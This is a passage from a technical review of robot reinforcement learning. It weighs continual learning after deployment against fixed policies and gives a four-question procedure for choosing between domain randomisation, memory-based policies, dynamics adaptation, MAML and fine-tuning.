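All these methods eventually stop learning, except policies that keep updating their memory. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument applies where the environment is too complex for the agent to reach an optimal policy and the agent still receives a trustworthy reward. In that situation, a fixed policy makes no use of information that could improve it. The environment also changes through wear, new circumstances and the agent's own actions, so performance declines until someone retrains the policy.

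The paper uses the sim-to-real gap as one of its three cases. It argues that randomisation and calibration both assume engineers can deal with the gap before deployment, and that no finite training phase can prepare a robot for everything that happens later.

The main objection is safety. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly and record how it fails, but each update produces a policy that nobody has tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either if its environment changes. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy.

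Their reply is right about slow changes such as wear, but an individual update is still risky. The successful deployments they describe are a code-completion tool and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Both receive enormous numbers of rewards, and a poor decision usually does little harm. A robot gets few rewards, and a bad action can break it. Negative adaptation is also a problem on familiar tasks, even without unforeseen events.

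One reasonable compromise for a robot is to keep learning from the data but change the active policy only occasionally, after testing the new version in simulation and then in a few supervised trials. Another is to reset to the original parameters before every update, as Nagabandi and colleagues' six-legged robot did.

### A decision procedure

Four questions are enough to choose a method in most cases.

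1. **Does the best action differ between environments?** If specialists trained at each end of the range also do well at the other end, use domain randomisation and don't adapt.

2. **Can recent observations reveal which environment it is?** Train one policy in simulation with the hidden properties as inputs, and another with only a memory of recent observations. If they perform about equally well, use the policy with a memory. For the sliding box, the evidence arrives only after the first shove, so the memory has to last from one rollout to the next. Test the policy in a second simulator too, because its inferences may fail outside the training range.

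3. **Is a reward available on the target?** If it isn't, adapt a dynamics model, or use a method such as FADA or NoRML that learns from the robot's movements. If the reward comes from noisy sensors, use the same noise in training.

4. **How many trials are affordable?** The boundaries below are rough, and they depend on how noisy the rollouts are.
   - With fewer than about ten, calibrate the simulator or adapt a dynamics model, since both can learn from every time step.
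   - With tens of trials, MAML is a candidate. Policy gradients suit short rollouts with few decisions, and batch hill-climbing suits long ones.
   - With hundreds of trials or more, start with ordinary fine-tuning of a domain-randomised policy. Add multi-fidelity rollouts if the simulator can reproduce the target's initial states.

MAML is therefore most promising when the best action varies between environments, a policy with memory can't identify the environment well enough, and the robot can measure its reward over a few dozen trials. Even then, it is worth choosing only if, in a second simulator, it beats an equally well-tuned and updated domain-randomised policy by more than the spread between training runs.
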